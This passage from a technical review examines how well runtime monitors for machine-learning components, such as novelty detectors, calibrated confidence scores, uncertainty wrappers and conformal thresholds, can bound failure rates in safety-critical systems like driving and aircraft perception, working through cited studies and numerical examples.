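Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because the novelty methods had no labelled failures to learn from. Labels don't explain the whole gap, since a simpler monitor trained on the same labels raised the figure only to 69%. The novelty methods did better when the images had changed substantially. On a mixture of drawings, paintings, craft objects, tattoos and bad weather, two of them reached AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the trained monitor. On sketches, one beat the trained monitor at identifying images in which the detector would find people. Novelty can therefore help predict failures under a marked shift, even if it is nearly useless on familiar images.

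The worked example assumed that flags and failures are unrelated within each group. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where they were nearly unrelated over a whole test set. A network that locates the runway in simulated images of an aircraft landing made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The novelty monitor measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flags extreme values. It flagged 19.1% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, while flagging the same share at random would have caught about 19%. A box monitor, fitted only to the network's correct detections, caught about as many errors with little more than half the flags.

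### What novelty scores measure

Novelty is different from failure, and many novelty scores also measure novelty poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on familiar categories. Such a classifier learns features that distinguish those categories from each other, but nothing in its training requires it to learn features that distinguish them from everything else.

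Some of these detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped the cats', because the training didn't require the network to tell the two animals apart. One such distance measure, the Mahalanobis distance, separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54.

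Even when a network's features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a distance score can obscure it by including features that don't matter. Li and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 categories. They looked at the unfamiliar images in advance and kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished them, which improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

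Other detectors use the classifier's uncertainty, which reflects how hard it is to choose among the known labels. The classifier can be very uncertain about a familiar photo that contains several objects, and confident about an unfamiliar one. It was confident about pictures of striped textures, for example, and uncertainty scores separated these from ordinary photos no better than chance. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and across 14 networks the uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

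This criticism matters less if the aim is to predict failures. A photo with several objects isn't necessarily unfamiliar, but the classifier may well mislabel it, so flagging it could still be useful. The feature-distance problem is more serious for safety, because a dog whose features in the network are similar to a cat's will probably get the label "cat" without any warning.

Li and colleagues tested the main remedies that researchers have proposed:

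- Combining feature distance with uncertainty helped on some data and not on others. Neither score helps when the network represents familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same way.
- Training the network to be uncertain about a set of sample outliers improved detection of most new categories. However, it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which a good network should handle.
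- Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how unsure a model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In one experiment, more training data made detection worse.
- Adding an "anything else" category worked only for things similar to the examples in it. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
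- Larger models improved slowly. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest model, its AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on the hardest set.

Another approach is to model the familiar data and flag inputs that are improbable under that model. Li and colleagues show why this can go wrong with a one-dimensional example, in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar data assigns −2 and +2 the same probability density, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left assigns lower densities to larger values, and its AUROC is about 0.92. Modelling familiar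 data more accurately doesn't reliably improve detection, because the best rule also depends on where the unfamiliar data lie.

### Why the detection rate is unknown

The same gap in knowledge prevents developers from quantifying a novelty detector's performance, which is why Kläs and colleagues left novelty detectors out of the stop-sign calculation. They call novelty detection a one-class task, meaning that developers have a representative sample only of inputs inside the operating scope. Developers can run the detector on fresh data from that scope, count the false alarms and calculate a binomial bound on the false alarm rate. To bound the detection rate in the same way, they would need a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs, which would have to include conditions that nobody has thought of. Tests on snow or foreign road signs are useful for comparing detectors, but the results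 apply only to those conditions.

In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted test images in several ways, and the share that the novelty monitor flagged varied widely. It flagged 99.8% of images with mild random noise but only 19.4% of those with a medium "frosted blur". That was hardly more than the 19.1% it flagged among uncorrupted images, even though the blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 39%. The monitor's overall detection rate in service would depend on how much noise and blur the aircraft met, and on corruptions the experiment didn't include.

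Theoretical results leave little hope of a general solution. *GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a novelty detector, also proves that for any detector and any familiar data, the detector does no better than guessing on some kind of unfamiliar data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

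Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions that make the task possible. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. To use this result, a developer would have to justify the value of τ for real camera images. There was no visible gap between dogs and cats in the features of the network trained without dog images.

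The false alarm rate does allow one inference from the flags. Let a be the false alarm rate, f the share of all inputs flagged in operation and w the unknown share that are unfamiliar. The detector can flag at most all of the unfamiliar inputs, so f ≤ w + a(1 − w), which gives

w ≥ (f − a) / (1 − a).

In the worked example, f is 5.9% and a is 5%, so at least 0.95% of the inputs must be unfamiliar. This ignores sampling error and assumes that the false alarm rate has not changed. A rise in flags can therefore show that a system is leaving its scope more often than its developers assumed. But a system can also leave its scope without a rise in flags. In the frosted-blur test, the share of flags barely moved even though every image was corrupted. The flags therefore provide only a lower limit on w, whereas a safety argument needs an upper limit.

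A location check, such as the GPS check in the stop-sign example, is different because it looks for one specific departure from the scope. Developers know where the border is, fleet records show how often cars cross it, and tests can show how accurately the receiver locates a car. So developers can estimate how much the check helps, though partly by judgement.

After the GPS check, about one demand in 4,000 is still out of scope and undetected. A novelty detector would reduce that to about one in 40,000 if it caught 90% of these cases, but would not change it if it caught none. The developer can't tell which is closer to the truth, so the detector serves only as what Kläs and colleagues call a "last line of defense" for problems the analysis missed.

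### Using novelty flags to enforce a scope

There is good reason to use novelty detectors even if they don't predict failures, because a failure-rate bound applies only to the conditions in which testers measured it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as another word for "unsafe", since a system can handle an unknown situation perfectly well. But they add that nobody can guarantee its safety there, because the safety case assumed a particular operating scope. On this view, it is right to flag an unfamiliar input and hand over control even when the system would have handled it correctly, because the safety evidence doesn't cover those conditions.

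Scope enforcement works best when engineers can write the scope down as rules. Dario and colleagues check the aircraft's position and angle against a defined approach path, using a rule-based monitor that they note engineers can verify and certify. But such a monitor can enforce only the conditions that its sensors measure. The scope in their example also requires clear daylight and good weather, which the monitor didn't check because the dataset had no weather records. The novelty monitor partly made up for this, flagging 95% of images with heavy simulated fog but only 40% with light fog.

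A novelty detector's boundary may also differ from the written scope. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European roads, whose scope excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European signs that appear in only a few training images. A detector trained on those images might flag a rare European sign and accept a Chinese sign whose shape and colours were similar to those in the training images. Training data can also include images outside the scope. Only 64% of the training images in the runway dataset lay inside the approach path that Dario and colleagues had defined, and they removed the rest before training. A novelty detector fitted to the full set would have treated out-of-scope images as familiar.

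Enforcing the scope doesn't lower the failure rate inside it. In the worked example, the component fails on 1,881 of the 940,500 familiar inputs the detector accepts, so the rate is still 0.2%. The rate among accepted inputs can rise if the monitor rejects mostly easy ones, which is another reason to test the component and monitor together.

The fallback also has to handle the inputs that the detector flags. In the worked example, it takes over about 100 times for each failure the detector catches. Dario and colleagues found that their scope, novelty and box monitors together caught about half of the network's errors but rejected 41% of the images. The network had been correct on about three-quarters of the rejected images. They conclude that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

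A developer could remove the unknown detection rate from the calculation by defining the scope as whatever the monitor accepts, since every out-of-scope input would then be flagged by definition. But the test data would then have to represent everything the monitor accepts in operation, including unfamiliar inputs that it fails to flag. In the worked example, the monitor misses 500 unfamiliar inputs, and the system fails on 25 of them. A test set drawn only from familiar conditions would contain none of these inputs, so the developer would have no evidence that the system fails on 25 of them rather than all 500. If it failed on all 500, the rate of unflagged failures would be about 0.24% of all inputs instead of 0.19%. To limit that risk, the developer needs separate evidence of how often the system encounters unfamiliar conditions, such as the fleet records in the stop-sign example.

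## Can a score be read as a probability of failure?

A confidence score looks more like a failure rate than a novelty score does, because it lies between 0 and 1 and refers to errors. Subtracting it from 1 gives a stated probability of failure. If that probability is calibrated, about 1% of the cases with a stated failure probability of 0.01 will fail.

If the scores were perfectly calibrated, their average over many demands would equal the share of demands that fail, so a developer could work out the failure rate without labelling any further cases. To get the rate of unflagged failures, the developer would add up the scores of the accepted cases and divide by the total number of demands.

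Even then, calibration would guarantee little about any single case. A monitor that gave every input the same score, equal to the overall failure rate, would be perfectly calibrated, as Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Distribution-free binary classification*, but it would be useless for deciding which outputs to reject. They add that perfect calibration is impossible in practice, because failure probabilities can only be estimated from data. A safety argument depends on how large the calibration error is and which cases it affects.

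### What an average error hides

The most common measure is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts labelled cases into groups by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed failure rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented monitor that gives only two scores:

| Stated failure probability | Cases | Failures predicted | Failures observed |
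|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90,000 | 9 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The gap is 0.0019 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.0019, or 0.0017. This error looks excellent even though the first group fails at 20 times the predicted rate, and that group contains the cases in which the system would act without a fallback.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) also uses two stricter measures. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap at any score, and the conservative calibration error, which the paper introduces, counts only gaps on the overconfident side. One of the paper's monitors, for a simulated car, had an expected error of 0.021 but a maximum error of 0.157 and a conservative error of 0.152. In the invented example, both stricter measures equal only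 0.0019. An error of that size is negligible for a weather forecast, but it is nearly twice a target failure rate of one in 1,000.

Grouping can also hide errors within a group. Suppose half of a group's cases have a score of 0.001 and fail 1% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.03 and fail 2.1% of the time. The average score and the failure rate are both 0.0155, so the measured gap is zero, even though the cases scored 0.001 fail ten times as often as their score implies. Gupta and colleagues note that, for continuous scores, estimates based on groups provably understate the calibration error.

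### Recalibration by curve and by bins

Developers can correct a miscalibrated score with labelled data that they did not use for training. One approach fits a curve that converts each raw score into a new one. Platt scaling, which Ruchkin and colleagues use, converts a raw score m into

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c × log(m / (1 − m)) + d)),

where c and d are the two numbers to fit. Ruchkin and colleagues can also make overconfident errors count for more in the fit, which pushes the result towards caution. Temperature scaling is simpler still and divides the network's raw outputs by a single fitted number.

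Fitting a curve with one or two parameters takes little data, but the curve's accuracy at high confidence depends on its assumed shape. Few failures occur at high confidence, so the fit depends mainly on the more numerous failures at lower confidence.

The other approach, histogram binning, divides the range of scores into bins and replaces each score with the failure rate that testers observed in its bin. This loses the differences between cases in the same bin, but it gives the developer the number of failures and cases in each bin, which a binomial bound requires.

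Gupta and colleagues proved that binning can have a useful "distribution-free" guarantee, but Platt and temperature scaling can't, however much labelled data the developer collects. A distribution-free guarantee holds whatever process generates the data, provided that the labelled and future cases are independent draws from it.

A continuous score gives practically every input its own value, so each value in the labelled data comes with a single outcome. The data would look the same whether every input fails with probability 0.5, or half of the inputs always fail and the rest never do, in a pattern too fine for the data to reveal. An interval for the failure probability that is valid in both cases must usually include 0.5 as well as the actual outcome, 0 or 1, so it must be about half as wide as the whole scale. Gupta and colleagues show that at 95% confidence the average width is at least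 0.45 for some distributions. If scores are grouped into a limited number of bins, many cases share each score and the interval narrows as data accumulate.

Fitted curves often reduce calibration error a great deal, but a developer who wants to derive a bound from one has to argue that the curve has the right shape.

If testers found 2 failures among 5,000 cases in a bin of very confident cases, the observed rate is 0.0004 and the binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.00126. This bound applies to every future case in the bin, even one that the network scored at one in a billion. If 80% of demands fall in this bin and the system flags all the others, the rate of unflagged failures is at most 0.8 × 0.00126, or about one in 1,000 demands.

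The 95% confidence applies to one bin. For the bounds on ten bins to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99.5% confidence, which raises this bin's bound to 0.00185. The general formula that Gupta and colleagues prove gives about 0.0052 for the same bin, partly because it also bounds the rate from below. Either way, the developer has to use other data to set the bin edges before counting.

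### Uncertainty wrappers

The groups don't have to be ranges of the network's own score. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which treats the component as a black box and groups inputs by the conditions in which they arise. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

1. Engineers choose measurable factors that might cause errors, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian.
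2. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these factors and a record of when the component was right. Each branch asks a question such as "is the pedestrian more than 15 metres away?", and each endpoint, or leaf, collects cases with similar failure rates.
3. On separate, representative data, the developers count the failures in each leaf and calculate an upper bound at a chosen confidence.
4. In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, follows the tree to a leaf and reports that leaf's bound. A separate part estimates the chance that the input is outside the operating scope.

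The wrapper therefore outputs a failure-rate bound for a group of situations, which is much closer to what a safety argument needs than a raw confidence score is.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests an extended version of the wrapper on a network that reads German traffic signs. As a car approaches a sign, the system takes a majority vote over up to ten images. Voting cut the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%, averaged over the approach. The extended wrapper also uses the history of the vote, such as the share of images that agree with the result. Its tree had at most eight levels and at least 200 calibration cases in each leaf, and Groß and colleagues calculated the bounds at 99.9% confidence. The lowest bound was 0.0072, which applied to 65.9% of cases.

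Small leaves can't support a failure-rate bound as low as 0.72%. At 99.9% confidence, a leaf with 200 cases and no failures has an upper bound of 3.4%. A bound of 0.72% requires at least 956 cases with no failures.

A more serious problem is that the cases were not independent. The roughly 110,000 calibration images came from only 392 filmed approaches to signs. Groß and colleagues made 28 copies of each approach with different simulated weather, dirt and lighting, and used ten images from each copy. If each approach counts as a single trial, which is the most conservative assumption, even 392 approaches without an error could not bring the bound below 1.7%. The stated confidence of 99.9% is therefore probably too high.

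In the same experiment, Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the failure probabilities of the ten images, which ignores such dependence, made nearly all the estimates overconfident. If each probability were 8%, the product would be about one in 100 billion, but the vote after ten images was wrong 3.7% of the time. Multiplication still had a better Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes) than a cautious method that used the highest of the probabilities, so a developer who chose by Brier score alone would have picked the less safe method.

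Wrappers also have abrupt boundaries. A pedestrian 14.9 metres away may fall in a different leaf from one 15.1 metres away and get a very different bound. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing the transitions, and all of them worked but made the wrapper slower and harder to interpret. Several of the methods also produce a continuous range of scores. Gupta and colleagues showed that such scores can't have a useful distribution-free guarantee, so the abrupt steps are part of what makes the bounds possible.

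Another family of methods, conformal prediction, outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared it with uncertainty wrappers and found wrappers more reliable for judging a single answer, a task conformal prediction is not designed for.

### CUBICS

Herd and colleagues define their groups by hand. For each situation in CUBICS, such as rain at night, the method counts the successes r and failures s. It then divides its opinion of the component into three parts that add up to one:

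- belief that the component works: r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 acts like two imaginary cases, which the method divides between success and failure according to a prior guess. With no data the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. If the system can't determine which situation it was in, it splits the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure happened, the system adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

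In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector they trained on BDD100K (100,000 annotated driving images), and counted how many people it found in the validation images. The table adds binomial upper bounds to their counts. These bounds assume that each person is an independent trial.

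| Conditions | People | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound | CUBICS uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 8,549 | 35% | 35% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35% | 36% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 157 | 42% | 46% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 77% | 91% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate is a precise average for this mix of images, but it does not show the separate results for foggy images. When Herd and colleagues weighted the results for each situation by how often it occurred and recombined them, they got the same average with about 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how common each situation is.

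CUBICS's uncertainty, such as the 0.083 for fog, depends only on the number of cases. It is not a confidence level or the chance that the estimate is wrong. To get a bound, an analyst has to use the probability distribution that the counts and the prior define. For fog at dawn or dusk, this gives a 95% upper limit of about 88% on the miss rate, slightly below the binomial limit of 91% because of the prior.

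The prior matters most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues raised the prior guess for the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for clear days stayed near 0.65, but the estimate for fog rose from 0.22 to 0.28. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a 33% detection rate for those conditions, which Herd and colleagues present as an improvement on a brittle estimate of 0%. For a safety argument, though, the prior moves the estimate in the wrong direction, because one miss in one attempt can't rule out a miss rate of 100%.

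Misjudged context is a bigger threat. To simulate a system that mistakes the weather, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into worse situations. The estimates for those situations became too optimistic, especially for situations with little evidence of their own. By the method's formulas, moving 1% of the clear-day cases into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated detection rate there from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty grows with such mistakes and conclude that the estimates don't become falsely precise. But in this example, the formula lowers the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, because it counts the misplaced cases as additional evidence.

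### The price of finer groups

Dividing the same data into more groups loosens the upper bound on each group's failure rate. For example, if ten equally common groups each have 2 failures in 5,000 cases, the pooled data have 20 failures in 50,000 cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.00058 at 95% confidence. If each group gets its own bound, and all ten must hold at once with 95% confidence, each bound is 0.00185, about three times as high.

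Unlike a pooled bound, separate bounds for each situation still hold if the mix of situations changes. If a developer knows the mix and expects it to stay the same, separate bounds are useful only for deciding which cases the system should reject.

Bounding one group's failure rate at 0.001 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. With ten groups, each needs about 5,300 such cases if all ten bounds must hold at once, or 53,000 in total. Ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 situations, which would need about 10 million cases spread evenly among them. Ordinary driving doesn't produce an even spread. In the BDD100K test, 22 of the 24,650 people were in fog at dawn or dusk, so finding 3,000 of them at that rate would mean annotating about 3.4 million people.

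Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations grows too fast for a realistic operating scope. They suggest hierarchical models, which could reduce the amount of data needed by sharing data between related situations, but the developer would have to justify the assumed relationships. Even narrowly defined groups can hide hard cases, such as people in dark clothing at night.

### Combining monitors of design assumptions

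Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe if some assumptions hold, for example that it starts within a range of positions and that sensor noise stays below a limit. Ruchkin and colleagues give each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate the monitors separately and combine their estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies. If two assumptions must both hold, the simplest method is to multiply their probabilities.

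The theorem for this method covers two assumptions and holds only under demanding conditions. The monitors' maximum calibration errors must not exceed known limits, e₁ and e₂. The two assumptions must be independent of each other at any given value of the combined confidence, which may be untrue if the same storm can violate both. Once a monitor's output is known, the combined confidence must also add no information about that monitor's assumption.

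Under these conditions, if the combined confidence is x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

(x − e₁) × (x − e₂).

Two numbers between 0 and 1 whose product is x must each be at least x, so each assumption's probability can fall below x by no more than its monitor's calibration error. The proof guarantees safety whenever both assumptions hold, so the chance of safety is at least as high as the chance that both hold.

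The guarantee is much weaker than the score suggests. With a combined confidence of 0.999 and calibration errors of at most 0.01, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.978, which allows 22 failures in 1,000 instead of one. The limits on these errors, e₁ and e₂, are hard to establish. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated with Platt scaling and estimated the errors by sorting scores into ten bins, which doesn't yield guaranteed limits. In a standard test problem where a simulated underpowered car has to climb a hill, the estimated maximum errors for the two monitors were 0.157 and 0.322. With errors that large, a combined confidence of 0.999 would guarantee a probability of safety of only 0.57.

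Multiplying the monitors' outputs together predicted failures better than either monitor did alone. For the car, the product had an AUROC of 0.78 for safety, against 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. For a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the product had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.80 and 0.66. But its probabilities of safety were still wrong by an average of 0.13 for the car and 0.11 for the underwater vehicle. Squaring the product made it conservative on average for the underwater vehicle, but not for the car.

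### Chances of safety from camera images

Many systems that steer directly from camera images have no such proof to monitor. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead trained networks to predict from recent images whether a system would be safe a given number of steps later. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars that drive by camera.

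Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error considerably. For one network predicting 60 steps ahead on the racing car, the error fell from 0.072 to 0.008. For the same kind of network predicting 90 steps ahead on the physical cars, it started at 0.28 and was still 0.075 after recalibration.

Mao and colleagues then put an error bound on each range of scores. They sorted separate validation cases into bins of equal size, drew many random samples from each bin, and measured the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of safe outcomes in each sample. They set the bound so that the gap in at least 95% of samples should not exceed it. Each case has to come from an independent run.

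On test data, the bounds contained the error about 96% of the time for the two simulated systems and 98.5% of the time for the physical cars. However, they apply only to the average of a group of predictions. The theorem covers only further samples from the same validation bin, so the evidence that the bounds hold for new runs comes from the tests.

The average bounds were 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the physical cars. With a margin of 0.092, a predicted failure chance of 1% is compatible with anything from zero to about 10%. This may be accurate enough to decide when a car should slow down before a difficult bend, but it can't support a claim of one failure in 1,000. Narrower bounds would require more labelled cases, including failures. Mao and colleagues used simulators partly because real driving datasets rarely contain many safety violations. Labelling just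 over 10,000 images from the physical cars took them five to ten hours.

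## What does conformal calibration guarantee about a monitor?

A developer can use a monitor's score to rank cases from least to most suspicious, without treating it as a probability, and then use labelled data to set the alarm threshold. Conformal methods are rules for choosing that threshold, and their guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated. With a poor score, keeping the miss rate down means more false alarms.

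### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead. The developer runs it on 99 labelled cases that were not used in its training and records the size of each error. The 95th smallest error becomes the limit. The model's next error will be within this limit with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof uses only ranks. If the 99 calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate ε, the limit is the kth smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The proof works for any model and any distribution of errors.

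For a classifier, the score measures how badly a label fits the input, and the method outputs every label whose score is within the limit. This prediction set contains the right label with the chosen probability. The method is called "split" because it keeps the calibration data separate from the training data.

### A threshold for misses

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea from right and wrong answers to any loss between fixed limits, such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to mark. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and let R(λ) be the average loss on n calibration cases. For a loss between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the smallest λ for which

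n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε. The extra term, 1/(n + 1), stands for one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine that the developer already knew the next case's loss at every setting. The ideal choice would be the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below ε.
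2. The actual rule assumes that the next case has a loss of 1, so the setting it produces is at least as cautious as the ideal one.
3. More caution never increases the loss, so the next case's loss is no higher than it would be at the ideal setting.
4. The ideal setting depends on the n + 1 cases as a group and not on their order. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any member of the group, so its expected loss at that setting equals the group's average, which is at most ε.

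For a monitor, greater caution means flagging more cases, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a flagged failure. The miss rate is a share of failures, so the calibration data need to contain only labelled failures. Luo (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this approach for warning systems because data on dangerous situations are expensive to collect. If the threshold misses m of n labelled failures, the rule becomes

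(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 199 labelled failures and a target miss rate of 5%, the developer can choose a threshold that misses up to nine of them. A target of 0.1% with no misses requires at least 999 labelled failures. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026), on robot control, gives the formula for this minimum as (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the target miss rate.

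The guarantee about misses requires only the failures to be exchangeable. A change in the acceptable cases may produce more false alarms, but it doesn't affect this guarantee.

### The average and the monitor in use

This guarantee is marginal, meaning that the 5% is an average over both the calibration sets the developer might have drawn and the new cases the monitor might face (*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, 2026). But a developer draws only one calibration set and may install the resulting threshold in thousands of vehicles, where the actual rate could be above 5%.

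The true miss rate of that one monitor may be higher or lower than the average. If the scores have no ties, the true miss rate follows a Beta(m + 1, n − m) distribution. With nine misses in 199 failures (m = 9, n = 199), the average is 5%, but there is a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 5% and a 5% chance that it is above about 7.8%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show this kind of spread. In one, they wanted a model to miss no more than 10% of the area of gut polyps on average. They calibrated it on 1,000 images, tested it on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, as the theory predicts, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images. Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025), in *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal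 Prediction*, also warn that the share of errors over many cases can vary widely around its average even when that average is controlled.

A safety argument needs a limit on the miss rate of the monitor in use, with a stated confidence. The developer can get one by applying the binomial formula to the labelled failures, with the permitted number of misses fixed in advance. This takes about three times as much data when there are no misses:

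| Target miss rate | Failures needed for the average guarantee | Chance that the true miss rate is above the target | Failures needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 38% | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 37% | 2,995 |

With 999 failures and no misses, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.3%, three times the target.

### Two robotic monitors

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds a conformal threshold into a complete control system. In the paper's simulator, an aircraft taxis down a runway while a network uses camera images to estimate its heading and its distance from the centre line. The network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. A fault is an estimate that is wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The monitor uses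 a novelty score from a second network, which compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. If the score crosses the threshold, the aircraft brakes to a stop.

The controller also makes sure it can always carry out the fallback. At every step it plans a normal route and an emergency one that doesn't need the camera, and takes only an action that fits both. In a separate simulation, a drone with this controller slowed before crossing a road until it had a way to land safely on the far side.

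Sinha and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 100 runs, using only the first fault in each. In these runs, a supervisor program with access to the aircraft's true position triggered the fallback as soon as a fault occurred, so the aircraft behaved up to that point as it would with a working monitor. In 900 new runs, the miss rate stayed within the calculated limit at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms at limits as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. But 100 runs yield at most 100 first faults, so the limit could not have gone below 1/101, or about 1%.

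*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only approximately. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that happens.

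The monitor uses the last three sensor readings and a linear model to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It compares the prediction with stored examples from safe and unsafe flights, and the score depends on which kind is nearer. To set the threshold, Feldman and colleagues simulated flights with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe ones, then took the readings from 0.25 seconds before each failure. With 50 failures, the rule allows four misses for a target miss rate of 10%, and the lowest possible target is about 2%.

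Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten calibration sets of 50 unsafe flights each and tested the monitors on 500 flights. The average miss rate was below the target throughout, except for one alternative design that slightly exceeded it. They attribute this to averaging over only ten calibration sets. That explanation is consistent with the theory, but an individual aircraft with one of the worse thresholds could still have a miss rate above the target.

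The monitor also uses the same 50 flights as both stored examples and calibration data. The Beta distribution above assumes a scoring method fixed before calibration, so it doesn't describe how much this monitor's miss rate varies. Bounding the miss rate with high probability would require new unsafe flights. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft is another random draw from the simulator's range of parameters. Feldman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

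Neither calibration method limits false alarms, so monitors with the same miss rate can have very different false-alarm rates. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested two monitors on a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. One monitor used only a camera and the other also used a touch sensor, and each had to stop the arm before it spilled any rice. They set the thresholds from 50 labelled spills, with a target miss rate of 12%. In 50 trials with a full bottle, both monitors missed 14% of the spills. With an empty bottle, which the arm could have tilted safely, the camera-only monitor intervened in 82% of trials and the monitor with a touch sensor in 40%.

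### From a miss rate to a failure rate

A miss rate doesn't show how common failures are. Feldman and colleagues' calibration set of 50 unsafe flights would have been equally good whether their simulator needed 500 flights or 50,000 to produce it. If the monitor missed 10% of the unsafe flights, 1 flight in 100 would be unsafe with no timely warning to the pilot in the first case, and 1 in 10,000 in the second.

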